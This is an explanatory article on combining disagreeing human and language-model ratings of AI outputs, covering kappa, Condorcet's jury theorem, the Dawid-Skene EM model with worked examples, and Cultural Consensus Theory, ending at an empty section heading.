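# Dawid and Skene's model and Cultural Consensus Theory for aggregating judgments of AI outputs

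## Why disagreeing ratings need a model

Developers of language models depend on ratings of what the models write. When several people or models rate the same output, they often disagree. Someone then has to combine the ratings into one judgment and decide how far to trust each rater, usually without correct answers to check against. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model and Cultural Consensus Theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986, both estimate the answers and the raters' accuracy together, from the ratings alone.

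In one conversation from DICES, a public dataset of safety ratings, a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot stays friendly, talks about the wonders of nature and changes the subject by asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial raters as a group called this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to find it acceptable, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

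This split is not unusual. To build the part of DICES that contains this conversation, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, then discarded 19 raters for poor work. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of those cases, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". Adding expert labels therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, because someone still has to decide whom to believe.

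Most annotation projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation, so the label depends partly on which raters were assigned. If 40% of all potential raters would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly drawn raters will call it unsafe about 35% of the time.

Such labels go into almost every stage of building a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Safety classifiers, which filter harmful text, learn from "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Benchmarks treat human ratings as the truth and score models against them. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that all of these uses rest on the assumption that human judgments, suitably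 combined, are a valid signal.

Many raters are now language model judges, which are language models that rate the output of another model or their own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: the judge scores a single answer (say from 1 to 10), picks the better of two, or grades an answer against a reference answer. Judges are cheap to run, but like people, they disagree. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. A common remedy, Ahn notes in *AGORA* (2026), is to take the mean or majority of several judges' ratings. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

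### Three readings of a split

The simplest explanation for disagreement is that some raters made mistakes. Some DICES raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Others rushed or gave every conversation the same label, and Aroyo and colleagues removed them. On this explanation, each item has a right answer, some raters miss it more often than others, and a good summary of the ratings gives less weight to the less accurate raters.

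Raters can also see the same thing and write down different numbers. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied people who scored the harmfulness of AI-generated images from 0 to 4. They separate how severe a violation looks to a rater from the score the rater gives it, since some raters may use only the ends of the scale and others may cluster their scores around a favourite value. Language model judges do the same. A lenient judge gives a 4 to lower-quality answers than a strict one does, so the same score from each can stand for different quality, as Ahn observes. The items may still have one right ordering, but the raw scores are not directly comparable. If different raters score different items, a mediocre answer scored by two lenient raters can beat a better one scored by two strict raters.

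The remaining possibility is that groups of raters hold different standards and each applies its own correctly. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session to calibrate their scores, but they still disagreed badly. They disagreed most about "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply marks the limits of what a chatbot can do. Psychiatrist A's average was 3.8 out of 5, and psychiatrist C's was 2.1. In interviews, C explained that a high score required the reply to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply not pose as therapy and that it suggest professional help. Averaging a 4 from A and a 2 from C would give a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

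It took an interview to show that C was applying a principle, because from the scores alone C seemed careless or harsh. C gave a 2 on boundaries to 92% of all replies, so knowing A's score barely helps predict C's. Among the replies that A scored 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, which on its own would look like a fixed offset between two users of one scale. C's scores also resemble those of the raters whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded for always giving the same label. Even interviews are imperfect evidence, since people often misreport how they reached a decision, a point that Oesterling and colleagues make in defence of their own method, which infers each rater's rules from the labels. With only three psychiatrists, the study also cannot show how common each standard is in the profession, but it does show that competent people can disagree in a stable way for reasons they can state.

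Rater error also seems to explain the smaller part of the disagreement in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of answers, and found conflicting preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned each one or more causes. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements, and factual or other errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters. Still, preferring short answers doesn't seem to be a mistake.

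The right response depends on why raters disagree. Raters who misunderstood the task need better instructions, and careless ones need replacing. Differences in scale use call for rescaling, while differences in standards call for a decision about whose standard should count, or whether to keep several. Oesterling and colleagues use similar categories, with vague policy wording in place of scale use, and acknowledge that the categories overlap because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values. Scale use and standards are also hard to tell apart when there are only two labels, since a rater with a low cutoff and a rater with a stricter idea of harm may both mark mild cases "unsafe".

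Any statistical model of ratings has to assume one of these readings, or a mixture of them, before it can estimate anything. The choice matters most for raters in the minority. If the model treats all disagreement as error but the raters hold two different standards, it will make the smaller group look like bad raters, because they keep disagreeing with the answers the larger group determines.

### Agreement is not accuracy

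Counting how often raters agree is a weak check on their ratings. Suppose two raters never read the outputs and each marks 95% of them "safe" at random. They both say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the outputs and both say "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time. If half the outputs were unsafe, they would still agree that often, but each would be right only half the time.

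Chance-corrected measures deal with this particular problem. The best known is Cohen's kappa. Let A be the observed rate of agreement and C the rate expected if each rater kept the same proportions of labels but handed them out at random. Then

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0, which is what the two random raters would get.

Kappa also has problems, which Passonneau and Carpenter describe in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. When one label is very common, C is high, which leaves little room for agreement above it. If both raters use one label 95% of the time and agree on 90% of items, kappa is (0.9 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Passonneau and Carpenter describe this pair as 90% accurate, which is not quite right. Two raters who are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, would agree on 82% of items and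 have a kappa of about 0.25. Their point still holds, because 0.25 is a low score for raters who are right 90% of the time. Kappa can also be misleadingly high, since two raters who get every yes-or-no question wrong agree perfectly and have a kappa of 1.

Kappa is one number for a pair of raters over a whole set of items, so even if it were trustworthy, we couldn't use it to determine the correct rating for each item. When the two raters disagree on the Everest reply, we can't tell from kappa which of them is right or which is the better rater in general. Kappa also doesn't measure how safe it is to believe them when they agree.

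### Majority vote and Condorcet's argument

Majority vote gives each item its most common label and counts every rater equally. The best argument for it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong (in the simplest version, all have the same probability of being right) and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as an odd-sized group grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% of the time in a group of nine.

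Those figures describe majorities in general, but the probability that a particular majority is right depends on how the vote split. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right with probability 0.938 overall, but only 0.845 after an 8–6 split, because six votes on each side cancel, leaving the same evidence as two advisers who agree.

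The 0.845 is a posterior probability, which means the probability of an answer given the ratings. Statisticians call the item's true category a latent class, because nobody observes it and it has to be inferred from the ratings. In the Everest case, the latent class would be "safe" or "unsafe", provided there is a true answer.

Once raters differ in skill, the posterior probability can go against the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an item that belongs either to category 1, which covers 20% of all items, or to category 2, which covers the other 80%. Two raters choose category 1 and one chooses category 2. The first two, however, are prone to seeing category 1 where it is absent: they put 40% and 30% of category 2 items there. The third rater misses only 10% of true category 1 items. To compare the two possibilities, multiply the share of each category by the probability of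 each rater's label:

- If the item is in category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- If the item is in category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The majority's answer accounts for 0.00975 of a total of 0.08655, so its posterior probability is only 0.11.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities in this way is valid only under conditional independence, which means that once the true category is fixed, one rater's error carries no information about another's. Good raters should still agree often across items, because they are looking at the same things. But the assumption rules out shared causes of error, which are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a hot room. Voting in secret does not solve the problem, since people who never speak to each other can still be misled by the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann,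 in *Jury Theorems*, imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Adding jurors to that trial would increase confidence in the verdict without making it more accurate. The problem also affects language model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that unanimous verdicts from nine judges were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voting would have predicted 99.99%.

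Dietrich and Spiekermann show that holding the shared causes fixed, along with the true answer, can make Condorcet's other condition fail, which is that each juror is more likely right than wrong. Among cases with misleading footage, for example, the jurors' errors may well be independent, but each juror is more likely wrong than right. Their repaired theorem assumes only that voters face problems they are good at more often than problems that mislead them to the same degree. Under that assumption, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their probability of being right does not, in general, approach certainty.

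All of this assumes that there is a correct answer, and critics of jury theorems have long doubted that questions of value have one. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that much depends on the wording, since asking what people prefer is different from asking what is better for a country. They also mention a hybrid view, on which there is a correct answer but it is specific to a group. That view fits safety ratings well, which is a problem for majority voting. If Millennials and older raters have different standards for how a chatbot should answer a flat-earther, the majority vote across both groups depends on which group has more raters. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES consistently flagged some replies that the overall majority had rated safe.

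Suppose there is one right answer and raters err independently. The best voting rule then weights each rater by competence, with a negative weight for anyone who is wrong more often than right. Setting these weights requires knowing how often each rater is right, which in turn requires the answers that the vote was supposed to supply. Agreement between raters can be used to estimate their competence instead. If raters are also better than chance, the accurate ones will tend to agree with the others more often than the inaccurate ones do, because the right answer is the only common influence on their ratings.

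## Dawid and Skene's 1979 model of observer error

Doctors who take the same patient's history can record different answers, and often nobody can say which was right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the right answers, for any question with a fixed list of possible answers.

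In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Anaesthetist 1 worked through the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four did so once. Each patient therefore has seven ratings, for a total of 315. The dataset, which is available online as *anesthesia* (2025), has no column for the patients' true condition.

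### The model

Each item belongs to one true category, and each rater reports a category with probabilities that depend on the true one. The model has two sets of unknown numbers:

- π(k), the prevalence of category k, is the share of all items that belong to it.
- θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that rater j reports category l when the true category is k.

A rater's θ values form a confusion matrix, with a row for each true category and a column for each reported one. A perfect rater's matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each row has its own values, so the model can describe a rater who is reliable with healthy patients and poor with sick ones. This flexibility requires many parameters. The four numbers in a row must add up to 1, so only three are free, and five anaesthetists with four rows each have 60 free parameters. Adding three free prevalences makes 63 parameters to estimate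 from 315 ratings.

Now take one item, and write yᵢⱼ for the label that rater j gave to item i. If we knew that the item was in category k, conditional independence would let us multiply the raters' probabilities together. We don't know the category, so we do this for each one in turn and add up the results, weighted by prevalence:

P(ratings of item i) = Σₖ π(k) × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here Σₖ means adding over the categories and Πⱼ means multiplying over the raters. A rater contributes one factor to an item's product for each time they rated it, and none if they skipped it. Multiplying the probabilities for all items gives the likelihood, the probability of the entire dataset for given prevalences and confusion matrices. Dawid and Skene's estimates are the prevalences and confusion matrices that maximize the likelihood.

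That treatment of repeats is questionable for anaesthetist 1. Someone who misjudges a form may well misjudge it in the same way a few weeks later, but the model treats the three readings as independent pieces of evidence. Anaesthetist 1 therefore gets credit for consistency, whether or not the ratings are right. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the 1979 paper did not model the effect of time on these ratings, and they also leave it out of their own analysis.

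Pullin and colleagues refitted the data with a Bayesian version of the model, which adds a prior, a mild initial assumption about which values are plausible. They estimated prevalences of 38%, 41%, 14% and 8% for categories 1 to 4. In this fit, all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate, and most of their errors were off by one point. For example, anaesthetist 1 gave category 1 patients a score of 1 in an estimated 86% of cases and a score of 2 in 10%. The category was almost certain for 40 of the 45 patients. Patient 3, one of the other five, had a 60% probability of being in category 2 and a 40% probability of being in category 1.

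The figures for category 4 are less reliable than they look because the fit puts only one of the 45 patients there. That is 2% rather than 8%, and the difference comes from the prior, which has roughly the effect of adding three imaginary patients to each category. The estimates of how each anaesthetist rates category 4 patients are therefore based on one real patient and an assumption.

The near-certainty about the other categories also depends on the model being right, since nobody checked the answers against the patients' actual condition. *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a post on the forum for the statistical software Stan, warns that raters tend to make the same mistakes on hard items, so the posterior probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than they should be.

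### Estimating answers and raters in turn

If we knew the true categories, we could fill in each confusion matrix by counting. If we knew the confusion matrices, we could calculate the posterior probability of each category, as Passonneau and Carpenter did for three raters in the example above. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used the EM algorithm, which alternates between the two calculations.

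The E-step (for "expectation") holds the prevalences and confusion matrices fixed and computes the posterior probability qᵢ(k) that item i is in category k:

qᵢ(k) = π(k) Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ π(m) Πⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

The M-step (for "maximization") holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the prevalences and the raters:

π(k) = Σᵢ qᵢ(k) / number of items

θⱼ(k, l) = sum of qᵢ(k) over the items that rater j labelled l / sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items that rater j labelled

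The M-step counts items fractionally. An item with a 70% probability of being in category 1 counts as 0.7 of a category 1 item, and the remaining 0.3 goes to the other categories. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Researchers now apply the same procedure to language models that label text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives these updates and recommends the method where several models label the same items and may have different biases.

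In a small example of one pass, raters A, B and C label five outputs, with 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". Our first guess at the probability that an output is unsafe is its share of "unsafe" votes.

| Output | A | B | C | Vote share for 1 | Probability of 1 after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
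| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

We start with the M-step because we already have a guess at the answers. The vote shares add up to 2.67, so the estimated prevalence of unsafe outputs is 2.67 / 5 = 0.533. A said "unsafe" on outputs 1, 2 and 5, whose shares add up to 2.33. A's sensitivity, the probability of calling an unsafe output unsafe, is therefore 2.33 / 2.67 = 0.875. A's specificity, the probability of calling a safe output safe, is 1.67 / 2.33 = 0.714. B gave the same labels as A, so B has the same sensitivity and specificity. C's sensitivity is 0.5 and C's specificity is 0.714.

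With these numbers, the E-step can reconsider output 4, which only C called unsafe:

- If it is unsafe: 0.533 × 0.125 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0042
- If it is safe: 0.467 × 0.714 × 0.714 × 0.286 = 0.0680

The probability that output 4 is unsafe is 0.0042 / (0.0042 + 0.0680), or about 0.06, down from 0.33. All five outputs keep their majority label. The probabilities for the three outputs on which the raters disagreed move closer to 0 or 1, while those for the two unanimous outputs move slightly away.

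A second pass raises the sensitivity of A and B to 0.97 and their specificity to 0.87, and further passes move both towards 1. C ends up with a sensitivity of one third and a specificity of one half, which is slightly worse than guessing, so an "unsafe" rating from C becomes weak evidence that the output is safe.

These results follow from A and B giving identical labels. Under conditional independence, only the true answer can make two raters agree on item after item, so the model counts their agreement as accuracy. But A and B could be the same language model under two names, and C might be the only reliable rater. The five rows of labels can't rule this out, because the labels and the estimates would be the same in either case.

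The example also shows that the EM algorithm tends to return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin and colleagues note already happened in the 1979 paper. Suppose an anaesthetist never gave a 4 to any patient whom the fit places in category 2. The estimated probability of that error is then zero, and because the model multiplies the raters' probabilities, a single 4 from this anaesthetist would rule out category 2 even if all the others chose it. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, observe that an accuracy estimate that reaches 0 or 1 stays there in all later rounds. They prevent this by keeping every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1, while Passonneau and Carpenter add a fraction to each count. In Bayesian versions of the model, the priors give the same protection.

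### How a confusion matrix corrects bias

A weighted vote gives each rater a single weight, so it can only reduce a poor rater's influence. A confusion matrix also records the direction of each rater's errors.

A strict rater might flag 95% of unsafe replies but also half of the safe ones. If half of all replies are unsafe, this rater is right 72.5% of the time. A vote weighted by accuracy would multiply the odds of whichever label the rater gave by 0.725 / 0.275, or about 2.6. Using the rater's confusion matrix instead gives the two labels different weights. An "unsafe" label raises the odds that the reply is unsafe by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, because the rater also flags many safe replies, while a "safe" label raises the odds that the reply is safe by a factor of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.

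Pullin and colleagues found such a difference among five dentists who examined X-rays of teeth for decay. All five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy, and dentist 5 alone reported decay in another 789. According to the fitted model, the other four were very accurate with healthy teeth but less so with decayed ones, and dentist 5 was much better with decayed teeth than with healthy ones, differences that a single accuracy figure per dentist would not have shown.

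With more than two categories, a rater can be wrong every time and still be useful. Someone who scores every answer exactly one point too high has an accuracy of zero, but once the model has estimated the confusion matrix, a 4 from this rater is as informative as a 3 from a perfect rater. Passonneau and Carpenter found a milder case when they asked people to pick the dictionary sense of words in sentences. When one annotator chose sense 1 of the verb "help", the model's estimate of the correct sense was often sense 6.

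The anaesthetists' errors have a pattern too. Pullin and colleagues compared the full model with a simpler one that spreads each rater's errors evenly over the wrong categories. The full model did better by 11.7 points, with a standard error of 3.2, on a measure of how well each model predicts patients left out of the fit. (They describe the simpler model as slightly preferred, but in their printed figures the full model does better.) The result makes sense if most errors are off by one point, because the simpler model assumes that a rater is as likely to mistake a 1 for a 4 as for a 2.

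The model can also give a rater's labels no weight at all. Passonneau and Carpenter consider a rater who answers "1" 90% of the time, whatever the true category is. Every row of this rater's confusion matrix is the same, so each label multiplies every category's score by the same number and has no effect on the result. That is the right treatment for someone who isn't reading the items. But Psychiatrist C gave almost every chatbot reply the same boundaries score because C was applying a principle. C's rows would also be nearly identical, so C's labels would have almost no effect.

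Differences in accuracy can also let one rater outweigh two. Suppose the two labels are equally common and a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 says "unsafe", while two raters with an accuracy of 0.6 say "safe". The probability of these ratings is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the output is unsafe and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is safe. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the output is unsafe. It would take six of the weaker raters, all saying "safe", to make "safe" the more probable label.

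Prevalence also matters. If only one output in ten is unsafe, the odds are 9 to 1 for "safe" before anyone votes and still 9 to 4 for "safe" after the same three votes.

### Why two raters are not enough

The last example assumed accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. In practice, the accuracies have to be estimated from the pattern of agreement between raters, and with only two raters, very different accuracies can produce the same pattern.

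Suppose both raters say 1 on 41% of the items, both say 0 on 41%, and the remaining 18% split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. If the labels are equally common, these figures could come from two raters who are each 90% accurate, or from a perfect rater paired with one who is 82% accurate, and either rater could be the perfect one. Having the same two raters label more items would not help, because all three explanations predict the same frequencies. A third rater who makes independent errors and is more accurate than chance would make it possible to distinguish these explanations. If one of the original two is perfect, the third rater will agree with that rater more often than with the other. The consensus model of 1986 starts from this kind of pairwise agreement.

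Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. For yes-or-no labels, Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give each of R raters a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate and add one prevalence, which makes 2R + 1 unknowns. There are 2^R possible combinations of labels, and their frequencies must add up to 1, so the data supply 2^R − 1 free numbers. With two raters, that is 3 numbers, too few for the 5 unknowns, but with three raters there are 7 of each.

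With seven parameters and seven independent frequencies, the model can be estimated but not tested. In Walter and Irwig's example, three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The estimated prevalence is 5.4%. Readers 1 and 3 missed about a quarter of the true cases and raised a false alarm on 1% of the healthy men, while reader 2 missed 36% and raised a false alarm on 3.5%. The standard errors of the miss rates are large, between 11 and 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men are estimated to have the condition.

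Walter and Irwig suggest that reader 2's figures could arise because reader 2 is less accurate or uses different diagnostic criteria. They add that the results would also fit if readers 1 and 3 make the same errors. Three readers are too few to distinguish these explanations, because the estimates use all seven free numbers. A fourth reader would have supplied 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, leaving six for checking whether the independence assumption fits.

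A model can have fewer unknowns than the data have free numbers and still lack a unique solution. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives a known example with three hidden categories and four yes-or-no measurements. It has 14 unknowns and 15 free numbers, yet infinitely many sets of values fit equally well. When three raters use as many labels as there are true categories, as in Dawid and Skene's model, a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal guarantees a unique solution, up to the names of the categories, for nearly all possible values of the prevalences and confusion matrices.

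"Nearly all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so values drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being an exception. Allman and colleagues consider this generally sufficient for data analysis. However, a rater who guesses at random is an exception that matters in practice.

If one of three raters guesses, only two are informative, and the ambiguity that arises with two raters returns. If that rater does slightly better than guessing, the ambiguity is resolved in principle, but precise estimates would require very many items.

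### Swapped labels and starting values

Even with many good raters, the data cannot determine which category is which. In any fit to the five outputs, exchanging "safe" and "unsafe" in the prevalences and in the rows of every confusion matrix leaves the probability of every pattern of labels unchanged. Rater A, who had a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.714, would then have a sensitivity of 0.286 and a specificity of 0.125. Statisticians call this label swapping, and a four-point scale allows 24 such versions of each fit.

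The starting values determine which solution the algorithm reaches. Starting from the vote shares leads to the solution in which the majority is mostly right, while starting from one minus those shares would have led to its mirror image, in which A and B are always wrong. Gao and Zhou explicitly choose the solution in which the raters' average accuracy is above one half. That choice is an assumption about the raters, and Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies" if too many raters give wrong answers on purpose.

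Starting values also matter because the likelihood can have several peaks. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" method. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a peak that is not the highest. It can also stay stuck at its starting point, as it does if we give each of the five outputs a 50% probability of being unsafe. A then appears to say "unsafe" on 60% of the unsafe outputs and 60% of the safe ones. B and C also each have the same rate for both groups, so no label carries any information and the next E-step returns 50% for every output. A common precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. For the chest X-rays, Walter and Irwig started from the majority opinion and needed only three rounds.

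Dawid and Skene said they did not know how accurate their estimates were, as *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) notes, and guarantees came more than thirty years later. Gao and Zhou studied yes-or-no labels from raters who each have a single accuracy p. With a suitable start, the share of wrong answers falls exponentially as raters are added, at a rate that depends partly on the average of (2p − 1)², which is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who is always right or always wrong. No method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor in the exponent. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) extended the result to full confusion matrices. They split the raters into three groups, estimate each group's average confusion matrix from how the groups' labels vary together, and use the result to start EM. One round of EM then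 comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* reaches the optimum with an estimator similar to this starting step, which suggests that the EM rounds are not essential. The EM guarantees need a good start from a large batch of items, as *Multi-Agent Fact Checking* (2025) points out, and Gao and Zhou's theorem requires more items than the square of the number of raters.

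These results assume that the model is correct. When it is, it can be much more accurate than majority vote. Gao and Zhou imagine a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else flips a coin. With 10,000 raters and 100 experts, the majority is wrong on about 16% of items, because the noise from the coin flips is as large as the experts' contribution. Dawid and Skene's method can identify the experts by their agreement and follow their answers.

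Gao and Zhou also describe a case where majority vote does better than Dawid and Skene's model. Suppose 9,900 items are arithmetic answers and 100 are legal ones. Half the raters are right on 80% of the arithmetic and guess on the law, and the other half are right on 80% of the law and guess on the arithmetic. With enough raters, majority vote does well on both because the guesses cancel out. Dawid and Skene's model has one confusion matrix per rater for all items, and the legal experts are guessing on 99% of them. The model therefore gives the legal experts almost no weight, and raters who are guessing decide the legal answers. Gao and Zhou prove that, with many raters and far more items, the method has at least a 30% chance of getting an eighth or more of the rare items wrong. They suggest estimating each rater's field of expertise along with the answers, but leave open whether any guarantee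 would still hold. The assumption of fixed categories can also fail, and Ahn notes that the model is misspecified when quality varies continuously.

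## The cultural consensus model of 1986

Anthropologists learn about a culture by questioning its members, whom they call informants. The anthropologists usually don't know the right answers or which informants know them. The second problem looked severe after H. Russell Bernard and colleagues found that half of what people recalled about their own contacts with others was wrong. A. Kimball Romney, an anthropologist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues replied that these errors followed a pattern. People's accounts of a single event were often closer to what usually happened than to the event itself, and social scientists tend to want to know what usually happens.

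Weller (2024) recounts in *A. Kimball Romney*, a memoir of her doctoral adviser, that Romney then used Bernard's data to show that the reliability of people's answers predicted their accuracy. The psychologist Charles Spearman had described the underlying principle in 1910, which is that how well two people's answers agree depends on how well each person's answers agree with the truth. William Batchelder, a mathematical psychologist, connected this principle to Condorcet's jury problem and formalized it as a model. Romney, Weller and Batchelder published the model in *Culture as Consensus* (1986).

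They drew encouragement from a study of the Aguaruna, an Amazonian people who grow many kinds of manioc. The anthropologist James Boster led informants through gardens, stopped at each plant and asked what kind it was. The informants who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when Boster retested them, so he inferred that agreement indicates knowledge. The retest is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can repeat the same mistake, as anaesthetist 1 may have done in Dawid and Skene's data.

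### Three assumptions

Suppose that several informants answer the same questions, each with L possible answers. An informant's competence, D, is the probability that they know the answer to a question and are not guessing. Romney and colleagues assume:

- Common truth: each question has one correct answer, which is the same for every informant. This rules out subgroups with their own answers, and questions of personal taste.
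- Local independence: this is conditional independence under another name. It rules out informants who confer, and also informants who picked up the same mistake from the same source.
- Homogeneity of items: each informant has the same competence on every question. This rules out questions that are harder than others, and informants who know one part of the subject better than the rest.

The model also assumes that someone who doesn't know the answer picks each of the L options with probability 1/L. Competence can't be negative, so the model can't represent people who are confidently wrong, and Romney and colleagues warn that such people can distort the results.

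Real questions are rarely equally difficult. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm to the method overall. But they advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any particular question, because that question may differ from the others. This is a serious limitation when judging whether a particular chatbot reply is safe.

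### From agreement to competence

An informant who knows the answer gives it, and one who doesn't still hits on it with probability 1/L. Therefore

P(correct) = D + (1 − D) / L.

With five options, for example, a competence of 0.7 gives 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76.

Informants i and j can give the same answer in three ways:

- Both know the answer: DᵢDⱼ
- One knows it and the other guesses it: Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/L + Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/L
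- Neither knows it, and both guess the same option: (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/L

Most of the terms cancel when we add these up, which leaves

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L.

If Mᵢⱼ is the share of questions on which the two informants actually gave the same answer, we can solve for the product of their competences:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × Mᵢⱼ − 1) / (L − 1)

The right-hand side is the match rate corrected for guessing. For true-false questions it is simply 2M − 1.

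A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns, so this model, like Dawid and Skene's, needs at least three informants. Suppose that three people answer true-false questions, with these results:

| Pair | Match rate | Corrected match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Multiplying the first two corrected rates and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so D₁ = 0.8. Then D₂ = 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 and D₃ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. We can therefore work out, without knowing any of the answers, that the three informants should be right on 90%, 85% and 80% of the questions.

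The same arithmetic fails if the informants are not independent. Suppose informant 3 copies every answer from informant 2. Informant 1 now matches each of them 78% of the time, and those two always match each other, so the corrected rates are 0.56, 0.56 and 1. The solution is D₁ = 0.56 and D₂ = D₃ = 1, which ranks informant 1 last even though informant 1 still knows the most.

### The eigenvalue ratio

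With 41 informants there are 820 pairs, which give 820 equations for 41 unknown competences. Because of sampling noise, no set of competences satisfies them all exactly, so Romney and colleagues choose the set that minimizes the squared differences between the observed and predicted match rates. They find it by factor analysis, which explains a table of associations by a few underlying variables, or factors. Here the table holds the corrected match rate for every pair of informants, and a single factor, competence, should account for it. An informant's "loading" on that factor is the estimate of their competence.

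An eigenvalue measures how much of the table a factor accounts for. If the assumptions hold, the first eigenvalue should be about the sum of the squared competences, and the others should reflect only noise. Romney and colleagues therefore check that the first is "several times" the second, that the rest are small and tail off slowly, and that all loadings on the first factor are positive. They don't give an exact cutoff for the ratio. Aunger's *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (1999) puts it at three, and Gatewood and Cameron's *Consensus Analysis and Subcultural Variation* uses about 3.5.

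A sample can pass this test even though some of its members share no answer key with the rest. Gatewood and Cameron asked 277 residents of the Turks and Caicos Islands 119 questions about tourism. The eigenvalue ratio for the whole sample was 4.5, above either cutoff, although the average loading was only 0.50 and nine people had negative loadings. When the researchers analysed each island group separately, the ratio was 7.2 on South Caicos but 2.3 among the 40 people from North and Middle Caicos, who had an average loading of 0.24 and eight negative loadings. These 40 people didn't agree with the other islanders or with one another, but there were too few of them to bring the overall ratio below either cutoff.

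### Recovering the answers

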